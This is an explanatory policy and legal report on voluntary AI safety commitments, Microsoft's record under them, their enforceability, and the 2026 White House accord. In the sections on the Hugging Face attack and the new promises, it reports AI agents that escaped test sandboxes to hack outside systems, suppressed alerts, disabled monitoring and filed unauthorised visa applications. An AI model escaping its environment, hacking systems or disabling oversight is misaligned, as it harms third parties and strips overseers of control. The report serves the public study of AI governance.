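The Hiroshima code has the longest list of measures, but the Seoul commitments are the most demanding if a company sets a serious risk threshold. A hypothetical company, Tarn, meets the White House security commitment by restricting access by job, watching for insider threats and keeping its model's weights on secure machines. To follow the Hiroshima code, it also needs building guards, regular security reviews and a process for dealing with vulnerabilities. Even then, it might be unable to stop a well-funded criminal group from stealing the version of its model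 that helped 40% of volunteers plan the production of a virus. Under the Seoul commitments, Tarn has to stop developing the model if it can't bring that risk below its threshold.

Meeting the Seoul commitments doesn't guarantee meeting the others, either. A company with a very lenient threshold could satisfy paragraph III even if it gave access to people whose jobs don't require it.

The Seoul commitments also led companies to publish more information. Wang and colleagues found no adequate evidence up to the end of 2024 that Cohere, Meta or Nvidia secured their model weights. All three published safety frameworks in early 2025. METR found measures for securing weights in these and every other framework it reviewed except Naver's, though it didn't judge the quality of the measures. The White House hadn't asked companies to publish such measures, whereas the Seoul commitments required them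 to publish a safety framework.

### Microsoft's promises

Microsoft joined five of the six schemes, all except Canada's code. It was one of the first signatories of the EU AI Pact, which Agence Europe put at 115, and it took up the Hiroshima code by reporting on it. The table counts each numbered promise, action or core pledge once. The Bletchley statement has no numbered promises for companies, so the table counts it as a single promise to work with governments on testing. A promise counts as a restatement if it mostly repeats something Microsoft had already accepted.

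| Text and date Microsoft joined | Promises | Restatements | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 8 | 0 | Safety policies written for the British summit, October 2023 |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 1 | 0 | The same document |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 | 9 | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 |
| EU AI Pact, September 2024 | 3 | 0 | A European Commission statement about all signatories |
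| Hiroshima code, April 2025 | 11 | 10 | Report to the OECD, which draws on the framework |
| Total | 39 | 19 | |

About half of Microsoft's 39 promises were therefore restatements. The nine from Seoul are the eight best practices and the promise to assess risks before release. In the Hiroshima code, only the action on training data, personal data and intellectual property was largely new to Microsoft. Someone else could classify a few promises differently. For example, the Hiroshima action on sharing information counts here as a restatement, even though it adds incident reporting.

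The total leaves out Microsoft's 2024 pledges on sexual images and the EU's Code of Practice, which is tied to a law. It also leaves out 14 commitments that Microsoft (2023) wrote for itself and dated two days before the White House announcement. About six of those overlapped with the White House list, but others went further than any government had asked. Microsoft promised to write a safety plan before training a highly capable model, and to support a licensing regime for such models. It also said that it, Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI would update the White House at the end of 2023 on standards that outsiders could use to evaluate safety, though the White House commitments set no such date.

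Microsoft reused some of its evidence, citing the encryption of model weights under three schemes. In July 2023, it promised to encrypt them both in storage and in transit "where applicable". In October, *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, the document for the British summit, described this as current practice. Nearly the same sentence appears in Microsoft's Hiroshima report of April 2025, without "where applicable".

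Some of the evidence also predated the commitments. Microsoft cited its AI Red Team, which it set up in 2018, in both the 2023 policies and the Hiroshima report. The 2023 policies also describe a board that Microsoft and OpenAI had used since 2021 to review models before release, "well ahead of regulation or external commitments".

The evidence for the EU AI Pact is thinner. The European Commission reported that all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the three core pledges, but that phrase could describe anything from a first meeting to a finished list of high-risk systems.

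### Common standard or repeated credit?

Companies and governments have usually described the overlap as progress towards a common standard. When the G7 issued its code, Inflection AI praised it in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* for building on the White House commitments so that they would operate globally. Microsoft had already hoped, in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), that the White House list would feed into an international code. The UK government presented the Seoul commitments as building on Bletchley Park.

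They had an interest in saying so, but a common standard does have practical advantages. A company that operates in 50 countries can run one security programme instead of 50. Repeating the commitments also brings in new signatories, such as xAI and Zhipu at Seoul.

Later rules adopted part of the voluntary texts. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice goes further and calls for measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Only one of the six voluntary texts, the Seoul commitments, included thresholds, so an idea didn't have to recur from summit to summit for lawmakers to adopt it.

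The less flattering explanation is that repetition lets a company get credit more than once for the same practice. The White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts all call for red-teaming, so a company that already has a red team can make and keep all three red-teaming commitments without hiring anyone. Microsoft's record fits this explanation fairly well, though the company didn't hide the overlap. Its 2023 policies marked which earlier commitments each section related to, and its Hiroshima report described "significant overlap in core expectations" between frameworks.

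Repeated reports on the same practice can also help outsiders follow a promise from plan to implementation. In July 2023, Microsoft expected to finish a system for marking images from its Bing Image Creator by the end of the year. In October, it reported that the tool automatically disclosed that its images were AI-generated. In April 2025, it reported that every image carried a record of its origin.

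For Microsoft, the new demands seem to have mattered more than the repeated ones. Microsoft wrote that its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) "has its genesis in" the Seoul commitments, which is unusually direct evidence that a commitment had an effect. The framework is also more specific about securing model weights than Microsoft's earlier documents. If a model poses a high risk, its security should withstand "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", and Microsoft should hire outsiders "where appropriate" to simulate a theft. For critical risks, Microsoft admitted that security practices still needed work and listed only measures it would "likely" need, such as physical limits on how fast data can leave the network.

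Microsoft also promises in the framework to pause if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk, although its own executives make the final decision on release. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers the company tracks. Microsoft's documents show no comparable influence from the eight best practices that the Seoul text repeated from the White House list.

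### What none of the texts required

Four useful duties are missing from all six texts, counting only the core pledges of the EU AI Pact.

None of the commitments sets a deadline for reporting an incident, so a developer could wait six months to tell a government that its model's weights had been stolen, by which time the thieves might have sold the model. The Hiroshima code encourages developers to share information with the authorities "as appropriate". Under the White House commitments, companies promise only to "work toward" sharing information about some kinds of danger. Canada's code asks developers to keep a database of reported incidents, but not to send it to anyone.

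None of the commitments requires an independent check of a company's thresholds. The Seoul commitments call for outside advice, but nobody outside the company has to confirm that a threshold is sensible or that a model is below it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asked for outside audits, but its code has no thresholds. Cohere and IBM accepted both texts, so in theory an auditor could check their thresholds before each public release, but there is little to check because Cohere's framework has no capability thresholds and IBM hasn't published a framework for severe risks.

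The texts also don't guarantee outside testers a minimum amount of time with the finished model. A company could give them an afternoon.

Finally, none of the six protects employees who report that their company is ignoring its promises, even though employees are often the only people who would know. It would have been realistic to ask for this protection. Microsoft's 2025 framework offered staff anonymity and protection from retaliation if they raised concerns about how the company was applying it.

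## Can anyone enforce the commitments?

Nobody can sue a company just for breaking one of these commitments. None of the texts is a statute or a contract, and none sets a penalty. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and a court would probably find that the White House gave the companies nothing that counts. Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if someone reasonably relied on it and lost out, but it is hard to identify such a person here. Congress may have felt less need to legislate because of the promises, but that kind of loss would not win a lawsuit. Even the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 binds them only morally.

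That leaves older laws, which penalise companies for misleading customers or investors and make them pay for injuries they cause through carelessness. A broken promise could be evidence in either kind of case. No court appears yet to have used these laws to punish a company for breaking a White House or Seoul commitment.

### Misleading consumers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business conduct. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). "Material" means likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC, which enforces the Act, doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone.

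The FTC has used this test against companies that broke privacy promises. In 2000, it sued Toysmart, an online toy shop that had told customers it would never share their personal details, then tried to sell its customer list when it went bankrupt. In 2014, Snapchat settled charges that it had told users their messages would disappear, even though recipients could easily save them. The FTC could act on these promises whether or not a privacy law had required the companies to make them.

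Suppose a company called Tarn accepted the White House commitments and copied them onto its own website, as OpenAI did. One commitment limits access to unreleased model weights to staff whose jobs require it, but 2,000 of Tarn's 3,000 employees can copy the weights. The promise is specific, and access records would show that Tarn isn't keeping it. Materiality would be harder to establish, because someone who uses a chatbot for recipes probably doesn't care who can copy the weights. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but Tarn could try to rebut that presumption.

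Tarn could also point to the word "intend" in the clause on how long the commitments last. A statement of intention is false only if the company didn't have that intention at the time, and Tarn could have meant it in 2023 and changed its mind in 2025. That defence is much weaker if Tarn left the promise on its website after dropping the practice, since customers would take it to describe what Tarn does now.

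The Seoul promise not to release a model above the company's own risk threshold is firmer. Tarn's threshold for help with biological weapons was 15%, and its repaired model scored 18%. If Tarn released the model and told customers that it was within the threshold, the claim would be false. But if Tarn skipped outside evaluations, the FTC would have little basis for a case, because the Seoul text calls for them only "as appropriate", and Tarn could reply that they weren't appropriate. The FTC would have even less basis for a case against a company that never set a threshold.

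The FTC would also have trouble showing that a safety promise was material, meaning likely to affect customers' choices. A promise about biological weapons mostly protects people other than the customer, unlike a promise about privacy. The FTC's case would be strongest if a company made a specific safety claim in its marketing, and much weaker if the promise appeared only on a government website.

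Even if a case succeeds, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5. It gets an order, often through a settlement, and can seek penalties later if the company breaks that order. Facebook settled privacy charges in 2011, then agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over charges that it had violated the settlement.

In October 2026, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). It asked for both marketing materials and documents on incidents and safeguards, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Curi's story. Investigators would need the two sets to compare what the companies claimed with what they did. In 2023, the FTC had already demanded OpenAI's public statements about its products' risks, according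 to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*. None of these accounts connects the demands to the voluntary commitments.

### State consumer law

States have their own consumer laws, and California's is unusually broad. Its Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's attorney general can sue without showing that anyone lost money, but private plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves.

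The closest precedent for AI safety promises may be Kasky v. Nike. In 1998, the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike under California law over its public claims about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that it was taking part in a political debate, which the US Constitution strongly protects. In 2002, the California Supreme Court ruled that such claims could count as commercial speech, which gets less protection, even though they were about Nike's conduct rather than its products. Nike settled in 2003, so no court decided whether its claims were false. Like Nike, an AI company might argue that a promise made at the White House is political speech.

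In June 2026, Florida brought a more ordinary kind of claim when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under a state law on deceptive practices, among others. It sought up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and messages assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. A court could dismiss the first as puffery, a boast too vague for anyone to rely on. The assurances to parents are more specific, and OpenAI aimed them directly at customers. Most of the White House commitments fall between the two.

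In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then paused training its most capable models and said it would not resume until it had added safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The judge had not ruled by mid-November. OpenAI had other reasons to pause, including an attack by its own AI agents that summer, so it isn't clear how much the lawsuit influenced its decision.

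### Misleading investors

Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule on securities fraud, must show that a company made a materially false or misleading statement and either knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. They must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

Safety claims can meet this test. The coal company Massey Energy had told investors that safety was a priority and that its accident record was improving. In 2010, an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people, and the company's share price fell. Investors sued over those statements, and the company settled the case for $265 million.

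Materiality is easier to show in securities law than in consumer law. Even a shareholder who doesn't care who can copy a model's weights would care about the lawsuits if somebody used stolen weights in an attack. Proving what executives knew is harder. A promise about the future can also get special legal protection if the company attaches proper warnings, but not in an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public.

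Anthropic, which was preparing such an offering in November 2026, warned investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). An investor who had read that warning would find it hard to claim that nobody had mentioned the danger, but warning that something might go wrong doesn't excuse a company that knows it already has.

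### Carelessness

The other route is negligence. Suppose someone steals Tarn's weights and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The family would have to show that Tarn owed the patient a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the death.

Tarn's White House promise would help mainly with the second of these. Courts treat a company's own rules as evidence of what reasonable care involves, but not as conclusive evidence. If 16 companies promised to limit access to their weights, Tarn would struggle to argue that this precaution was excessive. A court can also require more care than is normal in an industry. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though radios weren't yet standard on tugs.

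Cause and duty are harder to establish. If the thief got in through a software flaw, limiting staff access wouldn't have stopped the theft, so the broken promise didn't cause the death. Courts are also often reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's crime. If the only harm is financial, as it is after many cyberattacks, a negligence claim may fail for that reason alone.

A related claim, negligent undertaking, applies when someone takes on the job of protecting others and does it carelessly. Michael Lines made this claim against OpenAI, alongside several product liability claims, in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). The claim suits safety promises less well than it appears to, because the plaintiff generally has to show that the carelessness increased the danger or that somebody relied on the protection. Many courts also want more than a bare promise. A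 company that set up a poor testing programme could therefore be easier to sue than one that promised a programme and never started it.

### Promises that became law

Lawmakers have since made some of the promises compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow on 1 January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These probably include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a few others, but not most of the companies that made the Seoul commitments. The computing threshold in the EU's AI Act is a tenth as high, and models above it are presumed to pose "systemic risk" and need extra safety measures.

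| Promise | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (Seoul) | Publish one and comply with it | Publish one and comply with it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Report on each major model (White House) | Publish by the time of release | Publish by the time of release | Keep documentation for regulators |
| Secure model weights (White House, Seoul) | Describe the measures in the framework and follow them | Much the same | Adequate cybersecurity |
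| Share information on dangers (White House) | Report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report serious incidents without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The most important change in California is that large developers must comply with their published frameworks. If Tarn were large enough for SB 53 to cover it, the attorney general could seek a fine if it released its model at 18%, because that would break its framework. But Tarn would still choose its own threshold. It could raise the threshold to 20%, release the model, and apparently take up to 30 days to publish the change and its reasons.

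SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. This avoids the main weakness of section 5, because the state doesn't have to show that a consumer cared about the statement. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

Several of the promises are still voluntary in the United States. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. Neither state law requires a company to give a government institute early access to a model or to reward people who report flaws. Neither has a general ban on releasing a dangerous model, so the strongest Seoul promise legally binds a company only to the extent that the company's own framework repeats it. SB 53 protects some employees who report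 serious dangers, which none of the voluntary texts did.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking.

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If OpenAI had filed a report, it would have gone to the governor's emergency office, not to the public.

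Developers must also report one category that KQED's summary leaves out, which is a model deceiving them to get around their controls. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The requirement might be relevant to OpenAI's later report, in October, that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Whether this met the law's definition would depend on details such as how much danger it revealed.

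California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, since the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on violations of other laws.

Bonta relies on OpenAI's own promises. In the opening of the complaint, he alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He doesn't mention the White House or Seoul commitments in the opening.

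The commitments wouldn't have helped him much. The White House promise on red-teaming covers models that a company releases to the public, but these were experimental models in an internal test. At Seoul, OpenAI promised to assess risks during training only "as appropriate". By contrast, an assurance that a test environment is secure is a claim about the present that a court can compare with the facts. If the policies that OpenAI allegedly broke were part of its published framework, SB 53's duty to comply with that framework might also apply.

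OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published since the attack. His reply only partly answers the charge of secrecy. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

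The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total for both defendants would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading claim instead, and with a million customers the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which could cost it far more than $400,000.

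Before the Hugging Face hack, California had a promise from OpenAI that was not purely voluntary. In October 2025, OpenAI needed Attorney General Rob Bonta's approval to restructure, which let him obtain concessions that "safety will be prioritized", as his office put it in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), but it did not prevent the hack.

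Four days before California sued, four non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They also sued under the Unfair Competition Law, but their argument starts from executives' warnings about their own technology. The opening pages of their complaint quote Anthropic's chief executive putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. The groups argue that the companies are knowingly doing something dangerous, and they don't have to prove a broken promise to make that argument. But as private plaintiffs, they will probably have to show that they lost money or property.

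Companies that promise to slow down together also risk being sued for making that promise. A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Bot Mutiny. The Seoul promise is less exposed to such a claim because each company decides for itself when to stop.

### Would companies promise less?

The main argument against making promises enforceable is that companies would make fewer of them. If a broken promise can lead to a lawsuit, a sensible lawyer will change "we will" to "we aim to" or delete the sentence. A company that has made no promises can't be sued for breaking one, so the law could punish the companies that tried hardest.

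Some evidence supports this. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 began requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks. The company blamed competition, and nothing shows that the law influenced the decision, but critics of enforcement would predict this timing. But xAI removed specific thresholds from its framework in August 2025, before SB 53 passed, so companies also weaken promises when no such law applies.

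The reply is that a promise anyone can break without penalty tells the public very little. Suppose a company gains $4 million in goodwill by promising outside testing, but is fined $20 million if it breaks the promise. A careful company thinks it has a 5% chance of breaking it by accident, for an expected fine of $1 million, so it makes the promise. A careless company has a 60% chance and an expected fine of $12 million, so it doesn't. Customers can then tell the two apart, which they couldn't do without the fine because both companies would promise.

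If the fine were above $80 million, the careful company's expected fine would exceed $4 million and it would not promise either, which is what the critics fear. If the fine were below about $6.7 million, the careless company would promise too. The example assumes that someone finds every broken promise, and outsiders have rarely been able to do that with AI companies.

Lawmakers can limit the damage by setting a minimum. SB 53 lists subjects that every large developer's framework must cover, including how the developer secures its model weights and manages catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. A company can still write a weaker framework, but it can't avoid writing one. Lawmakers can also punish false statements about what a company has done more harshly than failure to reach an ambitious goal. A company that says it hopes to have outsiders test every model next year shouldn't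 be fined for falling short, but it has no good reason to claim that outsiders tested last year's models if they didn't.

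## What became of the White House commitments after January 2025?

The 2023 commitments outlasted the administration that negotiated them, and no company appears to have publicly withdrawn. But in September 2026 President Trump obtained a shorter set of promises from six companies, and the White House now follows up on those instead.

### Promises to an administration that has gone

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' commitments, which were older than the order and did not depend on it.

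The White House commitments carried no penalty, so unlike a law, they did not automatically stay in force when the president changed. They remained in force only in the sense that the companies still accepted them and somebody would object if a company broke them. The Biden staff who had negotiated the commitments, and could have called a company to ask about them, left in January 2025. Their successors had little reason to defend a text they hadn't written.

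The companies intended the commitments to last only until similar regulations took effect. California's SB 53 has arguably replaced some of them since January 2026, but only for the largest developers. The commitments may therefore have partly expired for OpenAI while still applying in full to Adobe.

The public can still object when a company breaks its promises, since they were made publicly and concerned public safety. In 2025, for example, Fortune accused Google of breaking its White House promise over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

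Anthropic had faced a similar complaint that March, when The Midas Project noticed that the company had removed the White House commitments from its website without announcing it. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them and that its site still described its progress. It said that to avoid confusion, it would add a section showing where that progress matched the commitments.

### Why the White House asked for new promises

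Trump came to office opposed to new AI rules. In June 2026, he issued an order inviting companies to let the government examine models for up to 30 days before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) described this as a marked change. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

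That month, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then all said AI development needed to slow down (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, about six weeks before congressional elections, 73% of respondents feared that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing down would be good (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

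Trump didn't want a slowdown, and on 29 September he promised that he would "never stifle" AI. He then had lunch with the leaders of AI companies at the White House and signed an agreement with them, called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. That day he also ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the agreement, as did Musk for xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX.

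All six companies except xAI had accepted the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the first seven signatories, are missing from the new list.

### The four layers

The agreement is about a page long, plus a page of signatures. Its core is "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of them in full. The table applies the four layers to an invented company, Tarn, which is testing AI agents that can use computers.

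| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | What Tarn might do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure they don't hack or access systems "in unintended ways" | Run software that cuts off any agent trying to leave its test environment |
| Internal oversight | "Empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Have a separate team stage 100 fake escapes and count how many the software catches |
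| Outside audit | Partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the controls | Hire a firm to stage escapes of its own |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from all these groups and ensure problems get fixed | Ask why the software missed 30 of the firm's escapes, and when Tarn will fix it |

Layers of review help only if they can fail separately. Suppose Tarn's internal team and the auditor each have a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw in the software. If they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the auditor reads only the logs the internal team selected, it will tend to miss the same flaws, and the chance stays close to 30%. The agreement calls for independent assessments but doesn't specify what access an auditor should have.

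It also has the auditor assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If Tarn designs its software to monitor one agent in a hundred and it does so, an auditor could truthfully confirm that it is operating as intended.

### What "morally binding" meant

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution, in a way", but didn't explain either phrase. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and predicted that they would be "policing each other". The White House announced no means of enforcement. Judging by his other remarks, he probably meant that executives who had signed alongside him would be ashamed to break their word, or afraid of what he and their rivals would say.

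Rivals are badly placed to police each other, though, because all four layers operate inside each company and none gives anyone the right to inspect a competitor. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump also told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex. He was arguing for self-policing, but he had just signed a document calling for outside auditors.

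Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would act if people misused the models. Duball noticed that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic the next month.

### Supporters and critics

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories were more cautious. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Mark Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the agreement "a start".

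In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, saw it as an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety.

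Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that the risks would fall only with legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that drives companies into unsafe decisions. None of the four layers affects how fast companies race, although some signatories had been asking for a slowdown that same month.

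OpenAI's recent history supports both sides. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the safety team could catch that kind of failure. But the internal safety committee that California had required OpenAI to have didn't prevent the Hugging Face attack.

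### Better or worse than the 2023 list?

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | Red-team major public releases, partly with outside experts | Monitor models during training and deployment |
| Problems that testers find | No duty to fix them | The company fixes them |
| Outside check on the company's controls | None | Auditor or evaluator |
| Role for the board | None | Independent committee |
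| Sharing information | Join a forum; work toward sharing dangers | Meet regularly to agree on standards |
| Public report on each major model | Yes | No |
| Protecting model weights | Yes | Not named |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Yes | No |
| Marking AI-made content | Yes | No |
| Bias, privacy and helping society | Yes | No |

The attention to training is probably the most valuable addition. The new promise to stop models from hacking covers internal tests like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which the 2023 promise to red-team didn't cover. Companies also promised to fix problems, which was missing from the 2023 text, though they didn't promise to do so before releasing a model.

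The new agreement is less precise than Wang and colleagues recommended for future commitments. In 2023 companies named specific dangers, including models that copy themselves, whereas the new text refers to "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It doesn't define "robust" controls, and it originally set no dates. The companies will also set standards together at their regular meetings, so they may end up writing the ones their auditors apply. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, the start-up AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025. Auditors could use that instead, but AI companies contributed to it as well.

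It fits its signatories much better. All six train large models, unlike Palantir, which in 2023 made promises about model weights it didn't have. It may even require too little of them, because Deutscher found that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. The board committee fits less well at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and so can decide who sits on the board.

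The public can verify less under the 2026 text than under the 2023 commitments. In 2023 companies promised to publish a report on each major new model, and Wang and colleagues could check whether they had. The new reports go to a committee of directors. An auditor may learn far more about a company's controls than any outsider did under the 2023 commitments, but the companies haven't promised to publish the auditor's findings.

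The agreement doesn't cancel the 2023 commitments, so in theory the five companies that accepted both have promised everything in the table. On future regulation, the new text says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

### From signing to deadlines

Trump gave the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the agreement. The meeting didn't cover any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

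The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". They also planned a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. If it works, the government will receive some of the information that companies promised in 2023 only to "work toward" sharing.

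On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each of the six companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
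| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

The agreement is easier to check because it has dates, which the 2023 list never had. Outsiders will be able to see on 1 January whether a company has announced its plan. They will know whether it has hired an auditor only if somebody announces it. The agreement also sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work, so a company could hire a firm on 30 December and have no findings a year later without missing a deadline.

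LaCasse called the deadlines "binding" in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but acknowledged that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan reported that the pledges remain voluntary. No deadline had fallen due by 6 December.

### Two more texts, from Paris and Dumfries House

Governments and companies signed a separate declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. The published text doesn't say who drafted it. It credits the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments with laying the groundwork for cooperation, but doesn't mention the White House commitments of 2023 or 2026.

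In Paris, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, "including during training and internal use". The White House agreement has no promise about shutdown, but the Paris signatories didn't say what level of danger would make them use the mechanisms. Paragraph IV of the Seoul text was an attempt to define that level. Governments committed to offer whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns, a commitment missing from the main texts of 2023 and 2024. Everyone agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, which would help outsiders compare companies if it happens.

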